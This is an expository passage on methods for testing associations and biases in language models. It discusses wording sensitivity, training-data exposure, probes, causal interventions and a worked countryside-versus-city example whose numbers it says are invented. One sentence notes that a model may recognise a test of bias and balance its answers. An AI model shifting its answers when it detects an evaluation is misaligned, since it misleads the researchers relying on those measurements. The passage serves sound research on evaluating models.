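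Rewording is still a useful check. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) used the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person to save several. The 35-billion-parameter model Aya-23 approved of diverting the trolley in 2.8 per cent of cases in the classic version and in every case in an equivalent version set in the sky. Familiarity with the classic debate could explain the difference, but so could ordinary sensitivity to wording. GPT-4o mini approved almost always in both versions.

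Exposure to an experiment during training can move a model's results towards the textbook finding, or away from it if the model recognises a test of bias and balances its answers. Hou and colleagues did not test for exposure and acknowledge that their published materials may be in the training data.

### Three claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim is that a model's behaviour differs between two conditions. Supporting it requires matched materials, several wordings and the right unit of analysis, but no access to the model's internals. This claim is enough for many purposes. For example, an employer whose model recommends men for leadership more often than equally qualified women has a reason to stop using it, whatever the internal cause.

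A stronger claim is that an internal state carries the difference between related and unrelated primes. Researchers usually test this with a probe, but a probe can succeed for trivial reasons. A model that has read "nurse" will be in a different state from one that has read "bread", and a probe can detect this even if the difference has nothing to do with the target word "doctor". A better test is whether the probe can distinguish related from unrelated primes on words it was not trained on. The evidence is stronger still if items with a larger internal difference also show a larger difference in behaviour.

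The strongest of the three claims is that this state causes the behaviour. Researchers test it by changing the state while keeping the input the same, then measuring the response. A large artificial change shows only that the state can influence the answer, as Che and Li's work on unknown names illustrates. Copying in a naturally occurring value tests whether the state normally influences the answer, and removing the state tests whether the model depends on it.

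Lin's workflow requires interventions only when researchers present a model as an explanation of human cognition. That is too lenient for claims about what causes a model's behaviour, which need an intervention even when they don't concern people. A successful intervention identifies a cause in the model, but it doesn't establish that people and models share a mechanism. The cause of the human behaviour needs separate evidence.

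### A test of one association

Suppose the hypothesis is that language models associate the countryside with honesty and cities with corruption. This association is less well known than the usual examples, so models are less likely to connect it with a published test.

The researcher chooses 40 word pairs, each with a countryside word and a city word, such as "orchard" and "subway". The words in each pair have the same number of tokens and about the same frequency in a large body of web text. Under one rule, the model must label countryside words "honest" and city words "corrupt". The other rule reverses the labels. The researcher measures the log-odds of the correct label over the other one before the model writes anything. The numbers here are invented.

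| Word | Countryside means "honest" | Countryside means "corrupt" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| orchard | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| subway | 5.5 | 6.5 | −1.0 |
| Average | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

The difference of 3.0 for "orchard" is misleading, because the model may prefer the label "honest" for any word. For "subway" the same preference works in the opposite direction, so it cancels out in the average. The association score for this pair is 1.0.

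Neutral controls apply the same labels to words for metals and fabrics, such as "copper" and "cotton". The researcher first asks the models to rate these words for honesty, as Apsel and Jones checked their non-social words with direct ratings before the main test. The control pairs should have association scores near zero, and the researcher subtracts their average from the main score. The controls also provide a baseline for the log-odds of the correct label. If the baseline is about 6.5, the reversed rule makes the main task harder, and if it is about 5.5, the familiar rule makes the task easier.

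Each pair appears in 20 wordings, with the labels in both orders, and the researcher averages these before any statistical test, so each model contributes 40 values rather than thousands. The study uses eight models with public weights, each from a different developer. If positive and negative scores were equally likely and the models were independent, at least seven of the eight scores would be positive about 3.5 per cent of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher because all eight models were probably trained on much of the same web text.

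A second task would show whether the score depends on the sorting rule. The model would pair words, as in Bai and colleagues' study and *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025). It would choose "countryside" or "city" for words like "truthful" and "bribe". Models that score high on one task should also score high on the other. In a separate conversation, the researcher would show each model a sample prompt and ask what the prompt is meant to test.

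For the intervention, the researcher uses sentences unrelated to the test to find the direction that separates the internal states of words like "sincere" from those of words like "fraud". Countryside words should lie further towards "sincere" than their city partners, and this gap should be larger than the one between metals and fabrics. The researcher then sets both words in each pair to their average value along this direction, does the same for "countryside" and "city" in the rule, and leaves everything else unchanged. The researcher uses half of the pairs to choose the layer and the other half to test the effect.

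If this difference causes the association score, the score should fall towards zero while the model keeps following the rule. Changes of the same size along random directions should have much less effect.

The researcher also decides in advance how small a score would be too small to matter, for example 0.2, which corresponds to a change of about 22 per cent in the odds. If the 95 per cent intervals lie entirely below 0.2 in most of the models, the result counts against the hypothesis. An interval from −0.3 to 0.6 would be inconclusive. If the score is clearly positive but the intervention reduces it no more than the random changes do, the behavioural finding still holds, but the proposed internal cause is probably wrong.
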